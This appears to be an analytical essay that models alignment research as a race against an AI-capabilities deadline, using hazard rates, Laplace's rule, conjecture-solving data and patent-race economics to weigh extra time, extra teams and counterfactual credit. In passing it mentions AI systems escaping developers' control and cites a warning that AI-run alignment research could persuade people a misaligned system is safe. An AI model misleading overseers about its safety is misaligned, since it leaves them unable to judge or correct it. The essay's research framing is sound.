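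The example is an argument against speeding up AI to get better systems to study. It holds that the work of observing how models behave is easy to divide among researchers, while finding the right concepts may require a new generation of researchers to learn the old ones and see their flaws. Much of the argument's force comes from treating 25 years as a fixed requirement. If 25 years were only an average, with the spread of the four-stage model, losing two years would reduce the chance of finishing any one piece from 60% to 53%. That is a substantial loss, but enough progress on the other 900 person-years might make up for it.

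The distinction undermines the earlier claim that 20% more effort over 5 years is as good as a sixth year, because only the sixth year helps with work that nobody can divide or speed up.

### Where the finish line is

Some researchers object to describing alignment as "solved" or "unsolved". We can tell whether a rocket reached the Moon without deciding whether engineers had solved the general problem of aiming rockets before the launch. These researchers would rather ask whether a particular AI system does what its developers intend, or what share of the resources under AI control ends up serving human purposes.

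The first of these questions still fits a model with a required amount of work, provided the requirement covers the systems that arrive at the deadline rather than all possible systems. The second fits badly because a share can rise gradually without anything being finished. It needs a model in which protection can increase by degrees.

People who agree that there is a finish line can still disagree widely about where it is. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith counts the problem as solved if people have built superintelligent AI agents, can safely use their main beneficial abilities, and have not lost control. He distinguishes this from avoiding the problem, by never building such agents, and from handling it, by building them but using them only for limited tasks such as mathematics.

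He also lists stricter standards that he does not adopt. One requires that people be able to progress safely to the most powerful systems that could ever exist. Another requires them to do so while keeping up with extremely incautious competitors. His own standard is weak enough that a developer could meet it too late, after someone else's AI had already escaped control.

Leike proposes a nearer target. He thinks researchers need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well, but don't have to align superintelligence themselves. This could require far less work from them, but it leaves the rest of the job to the AI. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, sets a much harder target. Transformer quotes him as saying that companies need to make their systems "millions of times safer" to bring the risk down to levels people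 accept from nuclear reactors or asteroids.

Carlsmith's definition also poses a problem for the formula F(z(T)), which treats the required amount of work as determined by the research problem alone. Under his definition, safety methods must use few enough resources that nobody loses control, given the actual competition. That limit depends on how careful the other developers are, so more reckless competitors could increase the work required as well as bring the deadline forward.

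It may also be hard to tell when the work is complete. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that research done by AI agents could convince people that a badly misaligned system is safe, even if none of the agents is trying to deceive them.

### Comparisons with steam engines and rockets

One way to estimate the required work is to look at how much past projects took. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a scale of possible difficulties for alignment that runs from trivial, through the steam engine, the Apollo programme and the P versus NP problem, to impossible. P versus NP is the unsolved question of whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. The Alignment Forum post that put alignment at about 10% done tried to attach person-years to this scale, again using rough estimates from chatbots.

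Making steam engines reasonably safe took 15,000 to 30,000 person-years, spread over two centuries. Rocketry took about 3.5 million, from the first equations to the end of Apollo. Alignment has taken about 10,000 person-years so far, using the middle of the post's range. Steam engine safety reached 10,000 in the 1880s, when the theory was largely in place and much of the remaining work was detailed engineering and inspection. Rocketry reached it around 1950, two decades before the first Moon landing. The writer thinks alignment looks further along than rocketry did at that point, but not as far along as steam engine safety did, and so places the total work it needs between the two.

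If the total work done keeps growing by 20% a year, the middle estimate reaches 25,000 person-years in five years. This would be enough, or nearly enough, if alignment takes as much work as steam engine safety did. If it takes as much as Apollo, the field would be less than 1% done, and at the same growth rate it would need about 32 years to finish.

The comparisons have other weaknesses:

- A person-year of research today probably achieves more than one did in the nineteenth century, as a commenter on the post pointed out. The writer replied that the 10% figure already allows for this, since it rests mostly on progress in the last five years.
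- Steam engines and Apollo are both known successes. A list of large projects that also included the failures would give a less encouraging picture.
- Steam engine safety had no natural finish line. The post stops counting around 1900 because the safety record was by then reasonable, and a stricter standard would have meant a larger total.

P versus NP shows why knowing the total work required would not be enough to predict when a problem will be solved. The post guesses that solving it will take between 6,000 and 60,000 person-years, a range that contains the whole estimate for steam engine safety. But P versus NP has been open for 55 years, and more money would not speed it up much because very few people are able to work on it.

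## When nobody knows how hard the problem is

In the memoryless model everyone knows the hazard rate, so ten years of failure are just bad luck. If nobody knows the rate, those ten years are also evidence that the problem is hard, even if each attempt is independent of the last.

Suppose there is a half chance that current methods cannot solve alignment at all, and that otherwise the hazard is 20% a year. The average hazard starts at 10%, as in the running example. A soluble problem stays unsolved for t years with probability exp(−0.2t), and an insoluble one always does, so after t years without success

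**chance that the problem is soluble = exp(−0.2t) / (1 + exp(−0.2t))**

This probability is 27% after five years and 12% after ten. Multiplying it by 20% gives the current hazard, which falls from 10% at the start to 5.4% after five years and 2.4% after ten.

Before any of those failures, the chance of success within 5 years is 32%, compared with 39% if the hazard is known to be 10%. When the hazard is uncertain, the chance of success never passes 50%, however distant the deadline.

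Repeated failure is also a reason to try something else. Suppose a second, unrelated approach has a known hazard of 5% a year. The field should switch to it once the first approach's estimated hazard has fallen to 5%, which takes 5.5 years of failure. If the deadline is 5 years away, it should never switch. The field switches because failure has lowered its estimate of the first approach's hazard, whereas the manager in Kim and Taylor's vaccine example gave up the two-step route because time was running short.

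### A range of possible difficulties

A belief about difficulty usually covers more than two possibilities. A convenient way to represent one is a gamma distribution, a family of curves over the positive numbers. It makes the probability of a hazard a proportional to a^(k−1) × exp(−ba), which gives an average hazard of k/b. If the true hazard is a, the chance of t years of failure is exp(−at). Multiplying the two expressions gives the same curve with b + t in place of b, so

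**hazard after t years without success = k/(b + t)**

**chance of success by T, seen from the start = 1 − (b/(b + T))^k**

With k = 1 and b = 10, the hazard again starts at 10% but falls to 5% after ten years. With k = 10 and b = 100, it also starts at 10% but falls only to 9.1% in the same time, because a larger k represents a more confident belief.

In the k = 1 case, the chance of success is 33% by year 5 and 50% by year 10. Extra time helps less than in the memoryless model, because the longer the problem goes unsolved, the more likely it is to be very hard. Two years beyond the fifth raise the chance from 33% to 41%, and ten raise it to 60%. Reaching 90% takes 85 extra years, against 18 when the hazard is known to be 10%. This is discouraging for Amodei's hope that a year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and for Lifland's hope that many years would make the risk very low.

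Uncertainty can also raise the forecast. These examples fix the average *hazard* at 10%, while the running example fixes the average *time* at 10 years. Very hard cases greatly increase the average time, and with k = 1 they make it infinite. Setting k = 2 and b = 10 returns it to 10 years, but the hazard then starts at 20% and the chance of success by year 5 is 56%. So two people can both say that alignment will take ten years on average, and the less certain one may be more optimistic about a 5-year deadline.

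### Laplace's rule and the arrival of AGI

The mathematician Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that every value of the daily probability was equally likely beforehand and got (N + 1)/(N + 2). By the same reasoning, something that has failed to happen N times in a row has a 1/(N + 2) chance of happening next time, which is k/(b + t) with k = 1, b = 2 and t = N.

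Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied this rule to AGI. With one trial a year since the Dartmouth meeting of 1956, usually taken as the start of AI research, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the rule gave a 1 in 66 chance of success in the next year and a 20% chance by 2036. Davidson rejected the result because the same rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting in months would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%.

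This problem with units arises whenever the rule is applied to continuous time. *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) gives the example of two seismologists whose region has had no earthquake for ten years. One treats the decade as a single trial and gets a 67% chance of another decade without an earthquake. The other counts ten yearly trials and gets 52%. Dividing the time into ever smaller trials leads to a formula that avoids the problem. After T years with no success, the chance of none in the next t years is 1/(1 + t/T), so a wait that has lasted 25 years has an even chance of lasting another 25. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the formula is too optimistic if there were good reasons from the start to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short.

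The formula also leaves open whether to measure T in years or in work. The Alignment Forum post that estimated the field's size counted work from 2001. If we measure in years, 25 years of failure imply a 17% chance of success in the next five. If we measure in work, the formula gives 60%, because at the post's growth rate the total work done would reach about two and a half times its current level over those five years. Work seems the better measure if research effort is what solves the problem, but the 60% rests on a starting assumption that gives little probability to the problem being very hard.

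Davidson's own model lets the user choose how hard the problem looked at the beginning. If the first trial has a chance of 1/N, then after n failures the next one has a chance of

**1/(N + n/v)**

which is k/(b + t) again, with k = v and b = vN. Davidson calls v the number of virtual successes, since a larger v has the same effect as having already seen more successes. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives an example with a first-trial chance of 1/100. A hundred failures reduce it to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10.

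For AGI, Davidson preferred a first-trial chance of about 1/300 a year, with one virtual success. He based this partly on 11 other ambitious technologies, which had taken a median of 75 years. The 64 failures then lowered the yearly chance only to 1/364, because failure is weak evidence if you already expected a long wait. This gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Defining a trial as a 1% increase in total researcher-years raised that to 8%, and defining it by computing power raised it to 15%. His overall estimate, which also allowed for AGI being impossible, was 8%, with plausible assumptions giving 1% to 18%.

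These estimates are for someone who has been isolated since 1956 and has heard only how many researchers and how much computing power AI has had since then, and that nobody has built AGI. Davidson lists as a weakness that the method ignores how close the field is to success and how fast it is approaching, so the 8% is not a current forecast. Applied to alignment, the method would ignore nearly everything researchers disagree about, such as how well today's techniques will work on more capable systems.

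### Three forecasts after ten years of failure

Suppose researchers have worked on alignment for ten years without solving it. Three of the models in the table average 10% a year in some sense. The first has a constant hazard of 10%, the second starts with an average hazard of 10%, and the four-stage model has an average finishing time of 10 years. The table also includes the half-chance case from the start of this section for comparison.

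| Model | Hazard at the start | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years | Chance of success in years 11–15, if none by year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, known hazard | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 39% |
| Uncertain hazard (k = 1, b = 10) | 10% | 6.7% | 5% | 3.3% | 20% |
| Half chance that it is insoluble | 10% | 5.4% | 2.4% | 0.4% | 7.5% |
| Four stages | 0% | 8.4% | 18% | 27% | 65% |

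After ten years without success, the hazard is 10% a year in the memoryless model, 5% if difficulty is uncertain and 18% if there are four stages. Someone who thinks the problem has stages can therefore reasonably grow more hopeful as the years pass, while someone unsure of its difficulty can reasonably grow less hopeful.

The ten years of failure do little to settle which model is right. The chance of seeing no solution for that long is 37% in the memoryless model, 50% with the uncertain hazard and 43% with four stages. Someone who initially gave the three models equal weight would now give them weights of 28%, 38% and 33%. The weighted average hazard would be about 11%, close to the memoryless figure, even though most of the weight is on the other two models.

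Completed intermediate steps are much better evidence. In the four-stage model, the chance of finishing no stages in ten years is under 2%, so if researchers have finished none by then, they should doubt the model. Finished stages also show how fast the work goes. Suppose the speed is uncertain too, with k = 1 and b = 2.5, so the average rate starts at 0.4 stages a year. After ten years with s stages finished, the estimated rate is (1 + s)/12.5 a year. If three of the four are finished, the chance of completing the last within five years is 74%. If none is finished, the chance of completing all four within five years is 0.7%. Someone who knows only that alignment is still unsolved cannot tell which case applies.

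Davidson found something similar when he compared his model with ones in which AGI requires several steps. The multi-step models gave a much lower chance of success in the early years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of his original model's. He made no assumption about how many steps researchers had already completed, so the models allowed for the possibility that only one remained.

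In alignment research, it is hard to tell whether a result is a real step toward a solution. A promising paper is weak evidence of progress if it was labeled a milestone only afterwards. The evidence is stronger if researchers had said in advance that a problem must be solved, and the solution then kept working on a later generation of systems. What a failure implies depends on what researchers have been trying. If there are a limited number of plausible approaches and each failure eliminates one, the next approach becomes more likely to work, even without a partial success. If researchers are repeating variants of one idea, failure mainly suggests that the idea is wrong.

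### Learning from other teams

When several teams work on the same problem without knowing how hard it is, each can learn from the others' progress. *Dynamic R&D Competition under "Hazard Rate" Uncertainty* (Choi, 1991) models a firm whose rival succeeds at an intermediate stage. This success puts the rival ahead and lowers the firm's chance of winning, but it may also show that the project is easier than the firm had feared. The firm may therefore speed up, whereas other models predict that a firm that falls behind will slow down or drop out.

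In alignment, only the encouraging half of this applies directly, because one team's success does not reduce the value of another's work. If ten years of failure have reduced the chance that the problem is soluble to 12%, a partial result that would be impossible for an insoluble problem raises that chance to 100%, whichever team finds it. If the hazard for a soluble problem is still 20%, the estimated hazard rises immediately from 2.4% to 20%. But in the capabilities race, a breakthrough by one laboratory can also encourage its competitors and so bring the deadline forward.

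Failure discourages firms in the same way. In Malueg and Tsutsui's *Dynamic Research-and-Development Competition with Learning* (1997), firms that do not know the hazard grow more pessimistic as time passes without success, so they spend less and may leave the race. In *A R&D Race with Dual Uncertainties*, Hussain derived a rule for a case like the one that opened this section, where the innovation is either impossible or has a known difficulty. Each firm takes the effort it would make if it were sure the innovation was possible and multiplies it by the probability it currently assigns to that. A firm whose probability has fallen to 12% does 12% as much research as it would if it were sure.

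More competitors make each firm work harder at first, but their failures add up faster, so everyone loses hope sooner. Hussain shows that if firms can enter at no cost, the race ends instantly because infinitely many failures at the start convince everyone that the innovation is impossible. His example of a less extreme boom is cold fusion. Two scientists in Utah believed a rival team was close behind, so in 1989 they announced that they had produced energy from fusion at room temperature without first checking the experiment. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result, most failed, and research tapered off to a low, steady level.

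Alignment funding could follow a similar path, but the models do not show that it should. A firm reduces its effort when the expected profit no longer covers the cost, whereas if unsolved alignment could lead to a catastrophe, even a small chance of success could justify a large budget. The sensible response to failure may then be to spend the same money on different methods.

*Competitive experimentation with private information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2010) models two firms competing for an invention, each with private evidence about whether it is feasible. A firm can see only whether its rival is still in the race. As long as the rival stays, the firm infers that the rival's evidence is fairly good, and so it stays longer than its own evidence would justify. When the rival leaves, the firm learns that the rival's evidence was worse than it had thought. It may then leave immediately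 and regret not leaving earlier, which the paper calls the survivor's curse.

So firms with quite different costs can abandon a line of research at almost the same time. One possible example, given in the paper, is fifth-generation computers. Teams in Japan, the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe all started work on these massively parallel machines in the mid-1980s, and all had stopped by the early 1990s.

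Alignment teams could make the same mistake if each sees the others' persistence with a method as a sign that it works. Publishing failed experiments would prevent this, and alignment researchers have less reason for secrecy than firms competing for a patent. But someone leaving alignment is harder to interpret than a firm abandoning an invention. Garriga-Alonso quit because he thought current strategies would be enough, while others might quit because they think no strategy will be enough.

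All these models also assume that everyone recognises a solution when it is found. Suppose instead that a solution to alignment has only a 50% chance of being convincing. If the problem initially had a 50% chance of being insoluble, then after ten years without a recognised solution, the chance that it is soluble is 36% instead of 12%. Most of that 36% is the chance that somebody has already solved it but the solution wasn't recognised.

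False successes cause the opposite trouble. Suppose that, in the same case, researchers also produce convincing but wrong solutions at a rate of 10% a year, whether or not the problem is soluble. A solution announced at the very beginning then has a 50% chance of being real. If the first one comes after ten years, its chance is only 19%, because real solutions have become less likely while the rate of wrong ones hasn't changed. Choi's encouragement can also mislead, since a false partial success would persuade other teams to put more effort into an approach that doesn't work.

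### How long mathematicians wait for a proof

Past research problems could help set the starting belief about the hazard. Mathematical conjectures are convenient because they often have a known starting date and a proof that others can check, and Davidson used them as one of his reference classes. The time taken to solve them varies widely. In a table of solved conjectures in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024), Heawood's took 78 years (1890 to 1968) and Adams's took 8 (1963 to 1971).

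Averaging such a table would underestimate the wait, because the average leaves out problems that are still open. Suppose mathematicians posed a large number of conjectures 50 years ago, each with a true average wait of 100 years. The ones they have solved by now would have taken only 23 years on average.

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, therefore included open problems. From Wikipedia's list of conjectures, they found usable dates for 144, of which 60 were resolved and 84 open. After removing waits of less than 20 years, where they thought the list was least complete, they found that an exponential distribution with a hazard of 1% a year, or an average wait of 100 years, fitted reasonably well. Three other distributions fitted about as well, and they conclude in their abstract that the data are too few and too unsteady for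 a meaningful conclusion.

Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, also uses conjectures from Wikipedia, with a method that counts each open problem for as long as people have been able to observe it. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fitted closely. That half-life is equivalent to an average of 169 years and a hazard of about 0.6% a year, so this estimate differs more from the other one than the 117 years suggests. A problem would have a 3% chance of being solved within five years on this estimate and a 5% chance on Hisano and Sornette's.

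Both samples have serious selection problems:

- Easy conjectures are missing. A problem that someone solves within a few years rarely becomes famous enough for such a list.
- Old conjectures may be more likely to be remembered if someone eventually solved them, which makes the waits look shorter.
- The number of new conjectures has grown by about 2% a year, roughly as fast as the world's population, so the samples contain few old problems and reveal little about very long waits.

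The times taken to solve conjectures can fit an exponential distribution well even if work on each conjecture is not memoryless. Mathematicians tend to solve the easier problems first, so the average hazard of those left should fall over time. If work on each problem also accumulates, that would raise the hazard, and the two effects could cancel out.

The forecast that prompted Hisano and Sornette's study shows how easy it is to overlook the years a problem has already gone unsolved. *New Scientist* had used 18 solved problems to estimate a 50% chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024. Hisano and Sornette put it at 41%. They say they allowed for growth in the number of mathematicians, but a constant 1% annual hazard also gives 41% for the 53 years from 1971, when the problem was posed, to 2024. By 2012, the problem had already been open for four decades, and the same hazard gives only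 an 11% chance of a solution between then and 2024.

These rates may no longer hold even for mathematics, now that AI systems are solving problems posed by Paul Erdős (Quanta Magazine, 2026). Bergal suggests using the waiting times only to the extent that open theoretical problems in AI resemble mathematical ones. But a proposed method for aligning an AI system has nothing like a proof that others can check, and most conjectures, unlike alignment research, had no deadline that might have led more mathematicians to work on them.

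## Being first compared with making the result come sooner

A firm that wins a patent race collects the whole prize, even if a rival would have made the same discovery a month later. Society gains only from having the discovery a month sooner. An alignment team that finishes first may have prevented a failure, or it may have narrowly beaten another team that would also have finished well before the deadline.

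Whitmeyer (2026), in *Distributional Competition*, states this gap without assuming any particular research process. Each of his firms chooses, at a cost, how likely it is to make a breakthrough by each date. To the firm, a breakthrough at time t is worth

**value of the prize at t × chance that no rival has finished by t**

When valuing one firm's success at time t, a planner who counts every firm's gains subtracts the expected value of what its rivals would have achieved after t. Firms don't subtract this, so in equilibrium they hurry more than the planner would like.

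For example, suppose that nine firms each have a hazard of 1% a year, that the prize is worth $100 million on the day of discovery, and that everyone discounts the future at 5% a year. A tenth firm with the same hazard can expect $6.7 million in prize money, before costs. The other nine lose $4.3 million of this because their chances of winning fall, and the remaining $2.4 million is new value created by the earlier discovery. This assumes that the prize equals everything society gains. If a patent holder collects less than that, the new value is closer to the firm's expected prize, and may even exceed it.

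### Ten teams and a deadline

Now suppose the nine firms are alignment teams. Adding a tenth raises their combined hazard to 10% a year, as in the running example, and shortens the expected wait from 11.1 years to 10. The tenth team makes the discovery one time in ten. When it does, the other nine would have needed another 11.1 years on average, because their research is memoryless. The rest of the time, the tenth team's work doesn't affect when the discovery is made.

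Without a deadline, somebody eventually solves the problem whether or not the tenth team joins, so the tenth team doesn't raise the chance of success. With a deadline, it changes the outcome only if it meets the deadline and the other nine would all miss it. For a 5-year deadline, the other nine all miss it 64% of the time and the tenth team meets it 4.9% of the time, so joining raises the chance of success by 3.1 percentage points. But the tenth team is first, and gets the credit, 3.9% of the time.

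| Years to the deadline | Success with nine teams | Success with ten | Gain from the tenth | Chance that the tenth gets the credit | Gain as a share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6% | 9.5% | 0.9 points | 1.0% | 96% |
| 5 | 36% | 39% | 3.1 points | 3.9% | 79% |
| 10 | 59% | 63% | 3.9 points | 6.3% | 61% |
| 20 | 83% | 86% | 3.0 points | 8.6% | 35% |
| 40 | 97% | 98% | 0.9 points | 9.8% | 9% |
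| No deadline | 100% | 100% | none | 10% | 0% |

Work is counterfactual if the outcome would have been different without it. Suppose the tenth team succeeds after one year. If the deadline is five years from the start, the other teams have four years left to find the same result, and there is a 70% chance that they would have failed. If it is 20 years from the start, they have 19 years left, and the chance is only 18%. Most credited work is therefore counterfactual only when the deadline is short.

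The teams' individual contributions add up to less than the value of the whole field. With 20 years until the deadline, each of the ten teams adds 3.0 points to the chance of success, or 30 in total, but removing all ten would lower it by 86 points. A donor deciding whether to fund one more team should use the 3.0, while a government deciding whether to have an alignment field at all should use the 86.

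A memoryless deadline has the same mathematics as the economists' discount rate. Money t years away loses value at a rate of 5% a year in the patent example, and a solution t years away becomes less likely to arrive in time at a rate of m a year. In both cases, the counterfactual share of the credit is

**m / (m + combined hazard of the other teams)**

with the discount rate in place of m for the patent. With m at 0.2, as before, the share is 69%. The tenth team then gets the credit 3.3% of the time and raises the chance of success by 2.3 points.

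### The deadline has to fall in the gap

The ten-team example is a case of a rule that holds for any research process. Let t₁ be the date when somebody solves alignment if a given team takes part, and t₀ the later date when somebody would solve it otherwise. Research succeeds with the team if t₁ is no later than the deadline T, and without the team if t₀ is no later than T. The team therefore changes the outcome only if

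**t₁ ≤ T < t₀**

Bringing a result forward by ten years achieves nothing if the deadline is later than both dates or earlier than both.

How often the deadline falls inside the gap depends on more than the gap's average length. The tenth team brings the discovery forward by 1.1 years on average, usually by nothing and occasionally by a decade or more. With a 5-year deadline, a research tool that brings the nine teams' discovery forward by 1.1 years every time raises the chance of success by 6.1 points, twice as much as the tenth team does. With a 20-year deadline, the tool adds only 1.6 points, about half as much as the tenth team, because the nine teams will rarely miss such a late deadline by 1.1 years or less.

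If the date of the deadline is uncertain, it could fall in any gap between an earlier solution and a later one. With a deadline hazard of 20% a year, moving a solution from year 5 to year 4 adds 8.1 percentage points to the chance that it arrives before the deadline. Moving one from year 10 to year 9 adds only 3.0, since the deadline has probably passed by then.

A partial result matters only to the extent that it brings the final result forward. In *examples of highly counterfactual discoveries*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter imagines a science whose important discoveries must come in sequence. Finding one a year early brings every later one forward by a year, so even a scientist who is only slightly ahead of the rest can have a large effect. In the four-stage version of the running example, finishing the current stage a year sooner has the same effect as having six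 years before the deadline instead of five, and raises the chance of success from 14% to 22%. This requires the next stage to start immediately. If the field is waiting for something else, such as a more capable model to study, the early result does not bring the final one forward.

An answer to the question *What are the best examples of progress in AI Safety research* says that researchers would probably have developed the effective alignment algorithms later anyway, and that the algorithms are mainly useful for speeding up work on their successors. The time gained by doing alignment work now may also shrink if AI systems take over much of the research. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* gives this as a reason to discount alignment work done by people now.

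### How close behind the others are

Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Long lists of such cases prove that simultaneous discovery happens, but not how often, because the compilers went looking for it. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, reviews studies that start from a whole population of projects instead:

- In 1966, Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics about being scooped, which means that somebody else publishes the result first. It had happened to 63% of them at least once. On their current project it had already happened to 1.2%, which Clancy doubles to about 2.5% per project, on the assumption that people were halfway through.
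- Painter and colleagues looked at 3,488 technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine and stayed in use. More than one paper introduced the same word in the same year in 5.6% of cases. Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible, because some of those papers shared an author.
- American patent officials decided 1,329 disputes over who had invented something first between 1998 and 2014. Set against about 6.3 million successful applications, that is 0.02%.

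Bikard wrote an algorithm that finds "idea twins" by looking for pairs of papers that later papers cite together. It found 10,927 pairs in a medical database of 29 million papers, but most papers have too few citations for the method to work, so this number doesn't show how common idea twins are.

If the chance of being scooped is 2–3% a year and stays constant after a team gives up, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody else publishes the result in the next twenty years. But important problems attract more people. In structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules, the most popular group of related proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy suggests the yearly chance might be 10% for an important idea, which would lower the chance that nobody else publishes it within twenty years to 12%.

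The difference matters a great deal for alignment. Suppose a team solves a necessary problem today. If the rest of the field has a hazard of 2.5% a year on that problem, it would have had an 88% chance of missing a 5-year deadline without the team, and a 61% chance of missing a 20-year one. If the hazard is 10%, these chances are 61% and 14%. Researchers working on the problem everyone considers central should probably use the higher hazard, while somebody with an unfashionable question might use one below 2.5%.

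Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, make the stronger claim that breakthroughs generally come in multiples. If every discovery had many seekers, each with the same small and independent chance, the number of discoverers would follow a Poisson distribution, in which large groups are very rare. They tested this on 12,564 influential papers from 1900 to 2020 with a high disruption index, a measure that rises when later work cites a paper without citing its sources. They treated papers that had displaced the same source as versions of one breakthrough. Large groups were much more common than a Poisson distribution predicts, both among these papers and in two historical lists and a database of proteins.

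The long tail is plausible, since some problems have far more people working on them than others, but the claim that breakthroughs are inevitable needs more evidence. Two papers can displace the same classic without making the same discovery, and the historical lists include only discoveries made more than once. The disruption index is also fragile. Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) show in *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* that one citation between twin papers can move it from its maximum to its minimum. The ten landmark papers on which the index disagreed most with their own measure all belonged either to a simultaneous discovery or to a discovery that the same team had split across two papers. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) goes further and argues that a high value may reflect only a change in what people cite.

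Secrecy seems to make rediscovery less likely. During the First World War, scientists cited papers from the other side 85% less than before. According to the research Clancy describes, the two sides drifted towards different topics rather than simply repeating each other's work. An alignment result that one laboratory keeps secret may therefore stay unknown to the others for longer than one would expect from the number of researchers.

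### What scientists get for finishing first

The loser gets more in a scientific race than in a patent race. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, estimated the reward for being first in structural biology, where journals require teams to upload their results to the Protein Data Bank before publication. The database keeps each upload confidential, usually for two to six months. If a second team uploads the same or a closely related protein during that time, it evidently finished its work without seeing the first team's result. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 5% of all projects.

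Scooped papers received 21% fewer citations and were nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Still, the scooped paper received 44% of the pair's total citations. Some of the difference could reflect better teams, since the winners were not chosen at random. However, Hill and Stein found the outcomes hard to predict from the teams' experience or prestige.

In one race, a team at the University of California, Irvine uploaded the structure of an enzyme complex a week before a team at Leiden University, which had collected its data seven months earlier. Irvine's result became public in June 2013 and Leiden's in August. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and was cited 52 times in five years, while Leiden's appeared in a less prominent journal and was cited 39 times. Without Irvine, the structure would have become public two months later. If the deadline for alignment research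 had a hazard of 20% a year, getting a result two months sooner would change the outcome at most about 3% of the time.

Credit depends on reputation as well as timing. When a prominent laboratory scooped a little-known one, it got 65% of their combined citations, but a little-known laboratory that scooped a prominent one got only 46%, less than the loser.

Scientists overestimate both the risk of being scooped and the citations they would lose. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27% and the loss of citations at 59%. In the database, the figures are 3% and 21%. Scientists choose projects and decide when to publish based on these beliefs, so a race can be intense even if the actual prize is modest. In a companion paper, Hill and Stein conclude that such competition makes scientists rush and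 lowers the quality of their results.

The losing team's work also has some value that patent-race models leave out. Teams scooped before they had uploaded anything took 1.4 years longer to upload than teams scooped afterwards. The slower teams tended to add more structures and more analysis of what the protein does, and often used the winner's result to improve their own. In alignment, a second team that independently reaches the same answer would provide a useful check.

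### When teams are not independent or interchangeable

The ten-team example assumes that the teams succeed or fail independently, but a team that only copies another may still win the credit by publishing first. More often, teams share an approach that may not work. Suppose nine teams use an approach that has a 50% chance of being workable, and each has a hazard of 2% a year if it is. A tenth team using the same approach raises the chance that some team succeeds in time by 1.9 percentage points with a 5-year deadline and 0.5 points with a 20-year one. If it tries an unrelated approach with the same odds instead, it adds 3.3 points with the 5-year deadline and 8.5 points with the 20-year one.

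So a longer deadline makes another team on the popular approach nearly useless, but makes a team on a different approach more useful. Nine teams with 20 years will almost certainly find whatever their approach can deliver. But that approach may deliver nothing, and only a tenth team working on a different one protects against that.

The example also assumes that the tenth team's money and staff would otherwise not have gone to alignment research. On that assumption, the team adds 3.1 points to the chance of success with a 5-year deadline. If its grant would otherwise have gone to a team half as productive, it adds 1.5 points, and if the grant would have gone to a team twice as productive, it lowers the chance by 3.0 points. The tenth team has the same 3.9% chance of credit in all three cases, so a funder who looks only at who made the discoveries can't tell the cases apart.

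Competition for credit can also push people out of a field. Hill and Stein found that scooped scientists were about 6% less likely to be uploading structures five years later. Their later work received 20% fewer citations, and for novices the drop was 34%. A team that wins by two months may therefore help drive out a competent rival before the next problem comes up.

The opposite extreme is a result that only one group would have pursued. With no competitors, credit and counterfactual gain are equal at any deadline. A lone team with a hazard of 1% a year adds 4.9 percentage points to the chance of having the result within 5 years, and 18 points within 20 years. Such cases are hard to identify, because once a result is public nobody sets out to discover it again. Einstein thought special relativity had been "ripe for discovery in 1905". Commenters on LessWrong consider general relativity a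 better candidate, since the two people who came close, Nordström and Hilbert, were arguably following Einstein's work.

Logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, may be an example from alignment-related research of a result that would have come later without Scott Garrabrant. A commenter who reviewed the earlier work judged that nobody else was close to it before him. Even if that is right, the result affects whether alignment succeeds only if the eventual solution depends on it.

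A discovery can also be decades early and still make little difference. Mendel worked out the laws of inheritance, but biologists neglected his work until several others had rediscovered the laws, so he hardly changed when anyone used them. An alignment method that developers ignored until somebody else reinvented it would make just as little difference.

Barbara McClintock had better luck with her backers. In the 1940s she concluded from maize crosses that some genes change position, and most geneticists dismissed the idea until molecular biologists confirmed it decades later. The Carnegie Institution gave her a permanent post that did not depend on her peers' approval, so she could continue. The commenter who tells this story adds that many neglected mavericks are cranks, so a funder can't find the next McClintock just by backing people the field ignores.

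## When AI progress changes the speed of alignment research

In patent-race models, each firm usually has its own research process, so one firm's progress doesn't change how fast another can work. Capability and alignment research are less independent. Capability research produces AI systems that now do part of both kinds of research, and some alignment results help capability research by making AI systems more useful.

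Against a random deadline, the chance of success was a/(a + m), where a is the yearly hazard of solving alignment and m is that of the deadline. Dividing the chance of success by the chance of failure gives the odds:

**odds that alignment comes first = a/m**

In the running example, a is 0.1 and m is 0.2, so the odds are 1 to 2, or a 33% chance.

### A speed-up that both kinds of research share

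Suppose AI tools double the pace of all research, so that a rises to 0.2 and m to 0.4. The odds are still 1 to 2, but the race ends sooner, after 1.7 years on average instead of 3.3.

This result doesn't require memoryless research. If both kinds of research always speed up by the same factor, the amount of work each does before the other finishes doesn't change, so they finish in the same order and a four-stage field keeps its 20% chance. Suppose alignment needs exactly 10 years of work at the present pace and capability research needs exactly 5. If both become ten times as fast, the deadline arrives after six months and alignment takes a year, which is still too late. Some alignment researchers therefore worry that a field that is behind when AI takes over most research will stay behind, unless AI helps it more than it helps capability research.

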